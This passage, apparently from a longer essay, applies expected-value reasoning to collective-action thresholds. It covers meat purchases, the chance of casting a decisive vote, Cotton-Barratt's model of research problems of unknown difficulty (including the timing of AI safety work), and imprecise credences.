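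Uncertainty makes this trap much smaller. With these numbers, Jill should refrain whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Jack will too, because her killing does harm only if he refrains, and that harm is ten times as large as the benefit of the extra pleasure. Similarly, if the 3,000 contributors are unsure enough about each other, each may have good reason to contribute, and they fail only if they are confident that they will fail. Chappell is right that this confidence needs a justification, but wrong if the claim is that the existence of enough willing people is sufficient to rule it out.

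*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* responds to such cases by replacing causal decision theory, which most consequentialists assume, with evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an act would bring about, while evidential decision theory counts whatever a person should expect given that they perform the act. If people resemble each other, one person's decision to contribute is evidence that many others will decide the same way, so the expected total given that decision may be much closer to the threshold. This could give each of the 3,000 contributors a reason to contribute, but only if their decisions are strongly correlated, and a causal decision theorist would object that no contributor causes the others to contribute.

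### Small shares and enormous losses

Aylsworth and Pham also model a burger chain that slaughters its own cattle. An average steer yields enough beef for 4,560 two-ounce burgers, or 4,104 if a tenth of the beef goes to waste. Since the chain can't slaughter part of a steer, it rounds the number it needs each day up to a whole number. A customer who has no information about how many other customers there are has a 1 in 4,104 chance of affecting one steer, whether the chain serves one million people a day or ten million. Someone buying a chicken sandwich would have a much higher chance of affecting a bird, because one chicken feeds only two or three people.

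Aylsworth and Pham conclude that appeals to thresholds can't support a general rule either for or against buying meat. That is fair, but their model does not support Budolfson. A threshold occurs every 4,104 burgers and adds one steer, so the expected effect of one burger is 1/4,104 of a steer, which is exactly the average effect. The share is small because one steer makes thousands of burgers, not because the threshold is far away. They also say that a customer who eats a burger every Friday for thirty years is highly unlikely to make a difference to even one steer, but on these figures the chance is nearly one in three.

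Their other example has the same limitation. They imagine two companies that torture a puppy to flavour their chocolate mousse, one after every 10 orders and the other after every 100,000. They argue that refusing the second company's mousse would require more caution than people show when they drive, since an average American driver has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in the next month. This is an argument about how much risk is acceptable for a given pleasure. It doesn't challenge the claim that expected and average effects are equal, because one order from the second company accounts for only 1/100,000 of a puppy's suffering.

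In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye defends the use of expected consequences and calculates the expected harm of one person's emissions as a proportional share of the total expected harm. The justification is that the chance of doing harm is proportional to the size of the emission, and that we know of nothing else that raises or lowers it. Budolfson thinks this premise is usually false. The calculation is correct if people have no evidence about how close they are to a threshold, but it can be badly wrong if they do.

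Nye considers the possibility of such evidence in a note replying to the philosopher Bernward Gesang. In Gesang's scenario, there is only one threshold, and people are almost certain that emissions have already crossed it and will make life impossible for mammals. Nye answers that further emissions might still do other harm, and that even the tiniest chance of influencing such a catastrophe could outweigh the benefits of emitting. Whether it does depends again on the tail. Suppose the loss is eight billion lives and one contribution has the same chance of being decisive as one T-shirt purchase. With the 1% tail, the expected loss from the contribution is 16,000 lives. With the bell curve and a standard deviation of 500, it is about a tenth of a life. If the threshold is ten standard deviations away instead of six, the figure falls to about a millionth of a billionth of a life, and no realistic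 increase in the size of the loss would offset that.

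## The chance of casting the decisive vote as a model

The estimates for Richard's customer varied so widely because nobody has good evidence about unusual months in the T-shirt trade. There is much better evidence about elections. When two candidates compete for a simple majority, the threshold is half the votes, so only the vote totals are uncertain, and polls and past results provide evidence about those. Voting is therefore the best-studied case of a single threshold, although published estimates of one voter's chance of being decisive have differed by thousands of orders of magnitude.

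A useful benchmark for the chance of casting the decisive vote is 1/n, where n is the number of voters. If a better government would benefit each of n citizens by $500, the total benefit is $500n, so a 1 in n chance of bringing it about is worth $500. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, compares three estimates with this benchmark. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf estimated the chance at roughly 1 in √n, which is about 1 in 11,000 for the 122 million voters in the 2004 US presidential election. In 2011 the philosopher Jason Brennan estimated it at about 1 in 10^2,659 for an election of the same size. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state polls from the week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate a 1 in 60 million chance for the average American voter, which Ord puts at about three times the benchmark.

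### One model behind both extremes

Banzhaf and Brennan used the same model. Each voter independently tosses a coin, and every coin has the same chance r of producing a vote for the favourite. If the coins are fair, all 2ⁿ sequences of votes are equally likely, and the chance of a tie is the fraction that split evenly. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) uses Stirling's approximation for large factorials to show that this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More exactly, it is √(2/πn), or about 1 in 14,000 for 122 million voters.

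Brennan set r at 50.5% instead of 50%, which multiplies the chance of a tie by (4r(1 − r)) raised to the power n/2. Here 4r(1 − r) is 0.9999, and its 61-millionth power is about 10^−2,656, so the chance of a tie drops to less than 1 in 10^2,659.

Half a percentage point matters so much because independent tosses average out almost perfectly in a large electorate. With 122 million voters, the favourite's share has a standard deviation of only 0.0045 percentage points. Banzhaf centred this narrow distribution on a tie, while Brennan centred it 110 standard deviations away from one.

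Neither version fits real elections. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, calculates that Brennan's figures give the underdog a chance of winning or tying of less than 8.84 × 10^−2,653. That is about as likely as winning a one-in-a-million lottery 442 times in a row, even though the polls in this race stand at 50.5 to 49.5. Ord adds a counterexample from the Australian state of Victoria, where 2.5 million people voted in 1985 and control of the upper house depended on a single vote in one province. Banzhaf's version makes a decisive vote too likely. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the 1/√n rule on American and European elections and rejected it, finding that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n.

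Brennan (2012), in *On the Probability of Being Decisive*, complained that Gelman had not explained where the mathematical models go wrong. The most likely mistake is assuming that votes are independent. The same scandal or recession moves many voters at once, and the same polling error can miss many of them, so a forecaster should be unsure what r is. According to *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, the distribution of vote shares in a large electorate is approximately the distribution one assumes for r. If r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, every result is equally likely and the chance of a tie is about 1/n. If r is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%, the chance is about 5/n.

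Election records fit this better than either extreme. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, found that one in 89,000 votes in US congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. If 100,000 voters each chose by flipping a fair coin, about one election in 400 would end in a tie.

### A lower bound from a single peak

Ord assumes only that a person's credence about the result has a single peak, which may lie anywhere, and that this person can assign a probability p to the underdog winning. He does not model voters. If n other people vote, where n is even, one more vote is decisive only if the others tie.

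The peak lies on one side of the tie, or exactly on it. On the opposite side, then, the results can only become more likely (or stay equally likely) as they get closer to the tie. That side contains all the results in which one particular candidate wins, so its total probability is either p or 1 − p, and therefore at least p. It consists of n/2 possible results, from the narrowest win to a unanimous vote. Their average probability is at least p divided by n/2. The narrowest win is at least as likely as the average, and the tie is at least as likely as the narrowest win, so

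**chance of a decisive vote ≥ 2p/n.**

The chance of casting the decisive vote is lowest when all of the underdog's possible winning margins are equally likely, so that a landslide is as likely as a narrow win. The lower bound is then 1/n if the candidates are evenly matched (p = 50%), 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1% chance. With a million other voters, these bounds are 1 in a million, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 50 million.

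If n is odd, a single vote can only make or break a tie, which is worth half an election. This can happen in two results, so the expected effect is about the same. If the winner needs a fraction m of the votes, where m is more than half, the longer side of the threshold contains nm results, so the bound becomes p/(nm).

A reader commenting on *A new argument for estimating the probability*, Gelman's blog post on the bound, objected that it only restates what one already believes, because the chance of a tie is 1/n times the height of one's credence curve at 50%, and that height can be anything. The math is correct, since the height of the curve is the threshold density in different units. But Ord's bound lets people use the chance of an upset, which many can judge reasonably well, to bound the chance of an exact tie, which few can judge directly. Gelman warned in the same discussion that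 1/n is not a minimum everywhere. He puts the chance of a tied presidential vote in California far below 1 in 20 million, which is compatible with 2p/n because the underdog there has almost no chance of winning.

Many elections have two stages: voters choose the winner of each district or state, and those results determine the national winner. The bound applies to each stage, and multiplying the two results gives a bound for the whole election. Suppose the local underdog has a 25% chance of winning and, if the local vote is tied, the national underdog has a 10% chance. With n₁ voters in the district and n₂ districts, a vote then has at least a 1/(2n₁) × 1/(5n₂) chance of deciding the national result. The national underdog's chance has to be estimated assuming a local tie, because a tie can be strong evidence of how the rest of the country voted. In a note on the forum version of *Casting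 the Decisive Vote*, Ord warns that if California ever tied, the rest of the country would almost certainly have voted so heavily Republican that California's result wouldn't matter.

### What Barnett adds

Barnett independently developed a similar bound as part of an argument that it is often rational for people who care about the public good to vote, provided two conditions hold. The *stakes condition* is that electing the better candidate benefits the average citizen by more than twice the cost of voting. The *chances condition* is that the probability of a decisive vote is at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens. If the average benefit is b, the total benefit is b × N. A decisive vote makes or breaks a tie, so it secures half of the total. A vote is therefore worth at least ½ × b × N × 1/N, or b/2, which is more than the cost of voting.

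Barnett derives the chances condition from two assumptions about the vote. *Partial unimodality* means that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half the votes as to get any particular smaller share. *Narrow upsets* means that if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that the other candidate leads by less than ten percentage points. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, eleven of the twelve favourites who lost did so by no more than ten points.

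Suppose the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Then the favourite has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains N/20 results, of which the tie is the most likely, so the chance of a tie is at least 5% divided by N/20, or 1/N. For an underdog with chance p, the bound is 10p/N, five times Ord's. The table compares the two bounds when credence about the favourite's share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

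| Underdog's chance of winning | Ord's bound | Barnett's bound | Bell curve, standard deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/n | 5/n | 13/n |
| 10% | 0.2/n | 1/n | 6/n |
| 1% | 0.02/n | 0.1/n | 0.9/n |

Both bounds are therefore conservative for anyone whose credence is roughly bell-shaped. In Brennan's example, one candidate is worth $33 billion more to the common good than the opponent. A vote for that candidate is worth $4.77 × 10^−2,650 under his model, but about $135 if the chance of casting the decisive vote is 1/N.

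### Two peaks with a valley at the tie

Barnett mentions one exception to the single peak. If one poll has a candidate at 55%, another has the same candidate at 45%, and a voter suspects that one is fake, a result of 50% is less likely than either figure. Liron and Enoch argue in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (2023) that such cases are not so contrived. In each of their examples, a candidate called Daisy is projected to beat Donald with 52% of the vote.

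In each of four examples, Daisy may be more likely to get about 48% of the vote than to tie with Donald. In the first, some voters may be hard for pollsters to reach. Daisy will get about 52% if the pollsters have solved this problem and about 48% if they haven't. In the second, a terrorist attack just before the election might move 4% of voters from Daisy to Donald. In the third, a guru whose followers make up 4% of the electorate might change his mind and move them to Donald. In the fourth, Donald represents a suppressed minority that seldom votes, and news that the race is close brings its members to the polls.

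As evidence that such things happen, Liron and Enoch cite the 2016 US polls, which included too few white voters without college degrees, and research on late swings and celebrity endorsements. They also cite Mulligan and Hunter's finding that closer results are generally more common in state legislature elections, except at very small margins. This evidence is weaker because the spread of margins across thousands of races is not one voter's credence about a single race.

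These examples show that we can't infer the chance of a tie from the underdog's chance of winning. Whether they make a tie improbable depends on how precisely each scenario predicts the vote. Suppose a voter gives 70% credence to a bell curve for a candidate's vote share centred on 52%, and 30% to one centred on 48%, both with the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of each curve | Bound that a single peak would imply | Actual chance of a tie |
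|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.7/n | 12/n |
| 1 point | 0.6/n | 5/n |
| 0.5 points | 0.6/n | 0.03/n |
| 0.25 points | 0.6/n | 0.000000000002/n |

When the standard deviation is 2 points, the curves merge into one peak. At 1 point there is a clear valley at 50%, but the chance of a tie is still about five times 1/n. It falls below 1/n only when the standard deviation is less than about 0.7 points. The voter would then have to be able to predict that Daisy will get either 52% or 48%, give or take about a point, depending on one unknown fact. Election forecasts are rarely that precise. Liron and Enoch have shown that partial unimodality can fail, but the chances condition can still hold when it does.

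Barnett replied to Liron and Enoch in correspondence, arguing among other things that the argument would still work in less competitive races. If Daisy is projected to get 54% and the possible error is 4 points, the extra peak falls right on the tie. Liron and Enoch doubt that this saves the argument in many real elections. They designed the example of the suppressed minority to block this reply, since the effect in that example occurs only when the race is close.

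Another reply was that voters hardly ever know where the extra peaks are, and can treat this as one more source of uncertainty about the result. For instance, if the 30% scenario in the table could involve an error of any size from 0 to 8 points, its probability spreads over shares from 44% to 52%, and it alone raises the chance of a tie to nearly 4/n, however narrow the curves. Liron and Enoch tentatively object that uncertainty about the shape of one's own probabilities is, they suspect, second-order, and may not belong in the same sum as uncertainty about the votes. They also think a voter may know too much about a particular local race to average over every possible error. This second objection is sound, and Budolfson makes the same point about Richard's customer. The first is harder to accept for anyone who has a definite credence in each scenario, because those credences already determine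 a single probability for a tie. It is stronger for someone who can't assign them.

*Utilitarianism and Voting* (Barnett 2024) restates the argument without discussing these examples. It still assumes a single peak, but replaces the assumption about narrow upsets with the assumption that the underdog has a less than 1% chance of winning by 20 points or more. It also requires the underdog to have at least a 15% chance of winning, and arrives at about 1.4/N. Barnett supports the single peak by citing the forecaster Nate Silver's explanation of his Senate model. Liron and Enoch cite the same explanation against the single peak, because Silver's 2014 forecast made it more likely that Republicans would hold 49 or 50 seats than 51, although 52 was the most likely number. But that forecast is about the number of seats in a chamber, so it is weak evidence about the distribution of votes in one race.

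### Safe seats, recounts and the wrong candidate

Even if the bound holds, its size varies enormously from place to place. Gelman and colleagues multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied if it were. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the result was about 1 in 10 million. *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote* (Brennan and Freiman, 2025) cites odds of 1 in 240 trillion for a voter in Washington, DC, in 2020. With $33 billion at stake, a 1 in 10 million chance is worth $3,300 and a 1 in 240 trillion chance about a hundredth of a cent. On these figures, Brennan and Freiman are clearly right to conclude that a well-paid worker in Washington would do more good by working another hour and giving the $100 to an effective charity than by voting.

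*Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), a reply to Barnett, also objects that a tie would lead to recounts and lawsuits, so judges would decide the election instead of a voter. But this leaves the expected effect of a vote about the same, as long as credence is spread fairly evenly over the totals that could lead to a dispute. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning the recount rises steadily from 0 to 100% over a range of 1,000 votes. One vote within that range changes the chance by only a thousandth, but the total is about a thousand times as likely to fall somewhere in the range as on one exact number. Ord makes the same reply.

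A more serious objection in the same post is that voters may be wrong about which candidate is better, since a government's effects last for decades and partisanship distorts people's judgement. Let q be the probability that a voter has picked the better candidate, and suppose the stakes are equally high either way. The expected benefit of the vote is then 2q − 1 times what it would be if the voter were certain. When q is 60%, the expected benefit is a fifth of that amount. It falls to zero at 50%, and below 50% the vote does expected harm. Barnett takes this seriously too, and describes an experiment in which most people who wanted higher taxes on the rich proposed a rate below the existing one. The objection concerns the value and direction of the change a decisive vote makes, not the chance of casting one. Both matter more when the threshold density is high, because a high density magnifies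 harm as much as benefit.

### From elections to other causes

Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, applies this reasoning to volunteering. Hundreds of children are drowning in a large lake, and a volunteer can either help build a fence around it or work as a lifeguard and save several of them. The fence builders will have either more than enough people without the volunteer or too few even with the volunteer. Freiman concludes that the volunteer should be a lifeguard, and thinks most political activism is like building the fence.

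The conclusion follows because the example leaves no chance that the fence is exactly one builder short. A volunteer who doesn't know which of the two situations they are in has a credence that peaks on either side of the threshold and dips at it. Some real projects may be like this. If people join a movement only when they see others joining, it will tend either to die out or to grow far beyond the size it needs. But when organisers recruit until they have enough people and then stop, totals will cluster near the threshold. Freiman himself describes an arrangement that lets donors see how near the threshold is. They each pledge $5,000 to a campaign that needs $10 million, and get their money back with a bonus if the pledges fall short. As the pledges approach $10 million, one more becomes more likely to matter.

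Where a single peak is plausible, Ord's proof works for any gap. Let p now be the probability that the other contributors will reach the threshold or the probability that they will fall short, whichever is smaller. Suppose their total can be at most W contributions above or below the threshold. The side without the peak then contains at most W possible totals, which have a combined probability of at least p and become no less likely towards the threshold. One more contribution therefore has at least a p/W chance of being decisive. In an election W is n/2, which gives 2p/n again. In the notation L × f × d, the threshold density f is at least p/W.

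A larger electorate makes a decisive vote rarer but more valuable in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Other causes may also lack this feature of voting. A catastrophe is more like the collapse of Kagan's fishing village, where the loss is fixed, so if W is a thousand times as large, the guaranteed expected effect is a thousandth as large.

The proof also needs a limit on W to guarantee any chance above zero. If p is 50% and the gap can't exceed 1,000 contributions, one more contribution has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decisive. If the limit is a billion, the guaranteed minimum is 1 in 2 billion. The minimum approaches zero as the limit rises, even if the others' chance of success stays at 50%.

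Barnett's narrow upsets assumption replaces the largest possible miss with a range that probably contains the miss, and the same can be done for other causes. Suppose a person expects a project to succeed without help, gives it a 20% chance of falling short, and thinks any shortfall is as likely as not to be under 500 contributions. Those 500 values then share a 10% chance. If the probability distribution has a single peak, on the side of success, one more contribution has at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of being decisive. In an election, the electoral roll sets an absolute limit on the miss, and polls and past upsets justify a much narrower range. A research problem may have neither kind of limit, because nobody may know even roughly how much work the solution requires.

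## When the amount of work needed is unknown by orders of magnitude

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model of problems that may need a hundred times as much work as expected, or a hundredth as much. The examples include building an economical fusion reactor and describing human values concretely.

In the model, a problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in dollars, person-years or some other unit of work. The problem is solved once total work reaches D, and anything less achieves nothing. This is a single threshold, so L × f × d still applies, with L as the loss that a solution would prevent. The model is for problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty is hard to estimate in advance. Proofreading a long book doesn't fit, because anyone who has timed a few pages can estimate the whole job.

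### Credence spread over orders of magnitude

Someone who knows nothing about the scale of D, the amount of work needed, should have the same credences whether they count the work in hours or in years. This is only true of a power law, in which multiplying D by ten always divides the probability density by the same factor. If z units of work have been done without success, D must be larger than z, and the power law becomes a *Pareto distribution*. The chance that D exceeds a larger total t is then (z/t)^α, where α determines how quickly this chance falls as t grows. Doubling the work done so far has a 50% chance of success if α is 1, and a 29% chance if α is 0.5. The chance that the next unit succeeds is about α/z.

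Cotton-Barratt took this distribution from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), which used it for the time until researchers can see a clear path to general artificial intelligence. Fallenstein and Mennen based this choice partly on Laplace's rule of succession. After z failures, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(z + 2) chance of success, which is almost the same as the chance under a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1.

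Few people are this ignorant. They may suspect that a problem is impossible, which a Pareto distribution rules out, or be confident that a solution is not days away. Cotton-Barratt therefore starts from a weaker condition, that a person assigns no more than about 30% probability to any tenfold range of difficulty. Plotted against the logarithm of D, that person's credence is likely to be a broad, smooth curve with one peak. A flat line approximates the middle of this curve reasonably well, usually to within a factor of about two. This flat line is a log-uniform distribution, which gives each doubling of D equal probability. The model needs a lower limit x and an upper limit y, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

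### The chance that the next unit succeeds

The chance of success by a total of z is the share of the doublings between x and y that the work has covered:

**chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x).**

Suppose the problem needs between 1 and 1,000,000 person-years of work, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten. The range covers six factors of ten, and 1,000 person-years cover three of them, so they have a 50% chance of success. With 100,000 person-years, the chance is 83%. Going from 10 person-years to 100 raises the chance as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Economists call this pattern *logarithmic returns*.

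The slope of this curve at z is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If z units have failed, the probability that remains is ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). Dividing the slope by this remainder gives

**chance that the next unit succeeds = 1 / (z × ln(y/z)).**

The lower limit no longer affects the chance of success. After 1,000 person-years without success, the next person-year has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of solving the problem. Under uniform credence, which gives every person-year up to the limit the same probability, the chance is about 1 in 1,000,000. After 100,000 person-years without success, the chance is about 1 in 230,000, compared with 1 in 900,000 under uniform credence.

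Uniform credence puts 90% of the probability between 100,000 and 1,000,000 person-years. Someone who holds it is nearly sure of the order of magnitude, and so does not meet Cotton-Barratt's condition.

The upper limit is hard to estimate, but it matters little. Raising it from a million person-years to a billion only halves the chance after 1,000 person-years, from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 14,000, because the chance depends on the logarithm of the limit.

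### Today's total and the final total

The figure of 1 in 7,000 is the chance that one more person-year would solve the problem now. It would be the chance of being decisive only if everybody else stopped work. If D is 1,001 and other people carry on, they will soon solve the problem without help. As with Kagan's butcher, what counts is where the total ends up. An extra unit is decisive only if D lies just beyond the total Q that others will finally spend. Given that the first z units have failed, the chance of that is

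**1 / (Q × ln(y/z)).**

The table applies this to the same problem, with an upper limit of 1,000,000 person-years and 1,000 already spent.

| Total that others will finally spend | Chance that they solve the problem | Chance that one more person-year is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 33% | 1 in 69,000 |
| 100,000 | 67% | 1 in 690,000 |
| 500,000 | 90% | 1 in 3.5 million |

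Under uniform credence, the last column would be about 1 in 1,000,000 in every row. Compared with that, log-uniform credence makes a contribution look far more valuable if the field stays small, and less valuable if others eventually put in more than about 145,000 person-years.

The figure of 1 in 690,000 is a third of the 1 in 230,000 given earlier for the same total. The earlier figure assumed that 100,000 person-years had already failed, whereas someone deciding at 1,000 must allow for a two-thirds chance that others will succeed before they get that far. (It is still about four times the minimum that a single-peaked credence guarantees.)

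An error in Q matters much more than an error in the upper limit, because making Q ten times as large cuts the chance to a tenth. So a prospective contributor to such a problem learns more from a forecast of how many other people will work on it than from a better estimate of how hard it could be.

If Q, the final total, is uncertain, the contributor should average 1/Q, not Q. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 10,000 or 190,000 person-years. The mean is 100,000, but the chance of being decisive is about 1 in 130,000, five times the figure in the table. Almost all of that chance comes from the case in which few others contribute.

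Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied this to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If human-level AI comes soon, people will have done less safety work by the time they need it, so each unit is more likely to be decisive. A few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave rough estimates. Their median answers were that AI within twenty years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the fifty years after that, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these makes work aimed at the early case about 3.3 times as valuable, even though that case is less likely. The probabilities date from 2015, and individual answers varied enough to reverse the result, but the tenfold difference in total work (Q) shows how that total can outweigh a difference in likelihood.

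That calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field grows in proportion to its current size. One extra person-year on top of 1,000 would then raise every later total by 0.1%. If the final total would otherwise have been 100,000, it would gain 100 person-years, and the chance of being decisive would return to about 1 in 7,000. In the notation L × f × d, the density f is a hundredth as large and d is a hundred times as large, so their product is unchanged. Under this assumption, the estimated value of work on the later case was about one and a half times that of work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt considers both assumptions extreme. Early work probably attracts some later work, especially in a new field, but not in strict proportion, and it can also displace work that others would have done.

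### The value of an earlier solution

A contribution can be worth something even if other people would have solved the problem without it. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt points out that most solvable research problems will eventually be solved, and that the main effect of extra work is to bring the solution forward. If people are spending R person-years per year on the problem when the solution arrives, one extra person-year beforehand makes it arrive 1/R years sooner. Similarly, Norcross's extra vegetarian makes the industry reach its next threshold 26 minutes sooner.

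Suppose a field has spent 1,000 person-years, now spends 100 a year, and grows by 10% a year. Each year then adds 10% to the total work done, which is an equal step on the logarithmic scale, so the yearly chance of success stays at about 1.4% until the work reaches the upper limit. Averaged over all possible solution dates, one extra person-year today brings the solution forward by about 13 hours.

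That may be worth a lot. If a solution is worth B per year and has a probability p of arriving before spending reaches the upper limit, an extra dollar is worth roughly

p × B / (R × ln(y/z)),

where R is now the current yearly spending. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success within a hundred times the work done so far. The result is about $22 for every dollar. These inputs are only illustrative, and the formula also assumes that other funders don't react. It doesn't carry over directly to preventing a catastrophe, where arriving early may be worth nothing extra as long as the solution is in time.

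### Many problems in one field

In the model, returns are logarithmic only in expectation, because the single problem yields nothing until it is solved. A field with many separate problems may actually have logarithmic returns. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field whose problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with benefits unrelated to difficulty. If about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000, each tenfold increase in work yields about the same benefit. The benefit then grows in many small steps, and one contributor's expected effect no longer depends on a single distant threshold. But if one discovery is worth much more than all the others, the field's returns will jump when that discovery arrives.

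Some evidence supports this pattern of logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns*, also by Cotton-Barratt, cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's finding that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources for science grow exponentially. US approvals of new drugs have followed a similar pattern. Another study found logarithmic growth in mature research fields but square-root growth in young ones, so extra work in a young field achieves more than the logarithm implies.

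Mathematics provides a more direct test, because each conjecture has one solution. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) examines 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled. A constant 1% chance of a solution each year fitted the data, while the number of mathematicians presumably grew at least as fast as world population, which grew by just under 2% a year. Thomas Kwa's 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* cites this as support for logarithmic returns. If the work on each conjecture also grew by 2% a year, the figures would fit a Pareto distribution with an α of about 0.5, so that each doubling of work would settle about 29% of the conjectures still open. The data are compatible with this model but do little to confirm it, because Hisano and Sornette could not distinguish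 an exponential distribution of waiting times from three alternatives, and they suspect that their list omits many conjectures settled within a few decades.

### What failure so far teaches

In Cotton-Barratt's model, z units of failed work show only that the problem's difficulty is greater than z. Real failures are harder to interpret, because they may mean that the problem is hard or just that people tried the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this ambiguity. A solver can spend resources to think of a new approach, which is either valid or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is.

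If the difficulty were known, the best policy would be to work on each approach for a fixed time and then drop it for good. When the difficulty is unknown, the failure of a second approach is evidence that the problem is hard. The first approach's failure then counts less against it, since even a valid approach would probably not have succeeded so quickly. The best policy is then to divide the work between both approaches before looking for a third.

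A solver can also learn less about a problem's difficulty from a long run of failures than from a short one. Suppose a solver has one approach, which has a 50% chance of being valid, and thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes half a year on average if the problem is easy and five years if it is hard.

| Years of work without success | Credence that the problem is hard | Credence that the approach is valid |
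|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 32% |
| 5 | 58% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 1% |

After twenty years, the solver is almost certain that the approach was flawed, and work on a flawed approach gives no information about the problem. Wu shows that if no new approaches appear, the solver's credence that the problem is hard always gradually returns to its starting value in this way. A solver who was willing to start, and who thinks even a hard problem is soluble, will therefore always try another approach eventually.

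This means that z in Cotton-Barratt's formula should not simply be all the work anyone has ever done. If 1,000 person-years went into a single approach that turned out to be flawed, treating them as proof that D exceeds 1,000 makes the problem look harder than the evidence warrants. If they went into many independent approaches, the formula's update is more reasonable. Wu's approaches are equally promising at the outset, but researchers normally try their best ideas first, so real failures are probably somewhat more discouraging than Wu's.

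Comments under Kwa's post discuss a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. One commenter thinks the chance of a solution in the next 100 hours could be below 1% if the student has used up every known method and can't learn new ones. Log-uniform credence can hardly give a figure that low. It puts the chance of success in the next doubling of work at ln 2/ln(y/z), which falls to 1% only if the upper limit y is 2^100 (about 10^30) times the work so far, z. Someone who puts the chance below 1% must be relying on other evidence, such as the student having no methods left to try.

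### Where the model breaks down

The simplest exception is a project that needs a known minimum amount of work. If a project includes a routine part that takes 1,000 person-years, it can't succeed with less, and the returns just above 1,000 may be much better than logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt's comment on Kwa's post gives the example of a COVID vaccine at the start of the pandemic. Increasing spending from $100 billion to $200 billion had an appreciable chance of vaccinating the world, but increasing it from $1 million to $2 million did not.

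A second exception occurs when credence spikes around a particular amount of work. People may know a slow but reliable method that would take about 100,000 person-years, and be unsure only whether a quicker one exists. Suppose they spread half of their credence evenly between 95,000 and 105,000 person-years. If the final total of work done falls in that range, one more person-year has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being decisive, compared with 1 in 690,000 in the table of final totals.

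If a problem may be unsolvable, the chance of success assuming a solution exists has to be multiplied by the probability that one does, which falls as work fails. Suppose that probability starts at 50% and that, if there is a solution, the work needed, D, is log-uniform from 1 to 1,000,000 person-years. The probability that a solution exists falls to a third after 1,000 failed person-years and to a seventh after 100,000. The next person-year's chance of success is then about 1 in 21,000 in the first case and 1 in 1.6 million in the second.

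The model also assumes that work adds up, with every person-year counting equally. But ten teams repeating one experiment do not make ten times the progress of one team, and solving nine of a problem's ten parts may leave almost all of the difficulty in the tenth. Cotton-Barratt expected that allowing for differences in resources and for luck would not change the results much, but this is doubtful where progress depends on a few people having the right idea. In that case, d, the effective addition to the total, may be close to zero for most contributors and large for a few.

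In the same comment, Cotton-Barratt calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting point that people should abandon once they understand how a problem is structured. The 1 in 690,000 chance is therefore a reasonable first estimate for someone who knows only the rough limits and the likely final total. It deserves much less trust than a polling-based estimate of a tied election, because its inputs are one person's judgements about which difficulties are plausible, and someone equally well informed could judge differently.

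## When no single probability can be given for the threshold's location

If equally well-informed people can reasonably disagree about how much work a problem needs, then choosing one probability distribution over another is partly arbitrary. Some philosophers conclude that a person with so little evidence should not choose one, and should instead have *imprecise credences*, a belief state that consists of a set of probability functions. The threshold density f and the expected effect of one contribution then become ranges instead of single numbers.

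Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, illustrates imprecise credences before arguing against them. A stranger on the street takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No statistics or symmetries single out 18%, 54% or 91% as the probability that the next object is toothpaste, so a range such as 10% to 80% may seem a better answer. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who argued in 2005 that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and not just a result of people's limited ability to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set of probability functions that represents a person's beliefs to a committee whose members each hold a precise view. Each member updates on new evidence, and the updated functions make up the new belief state.

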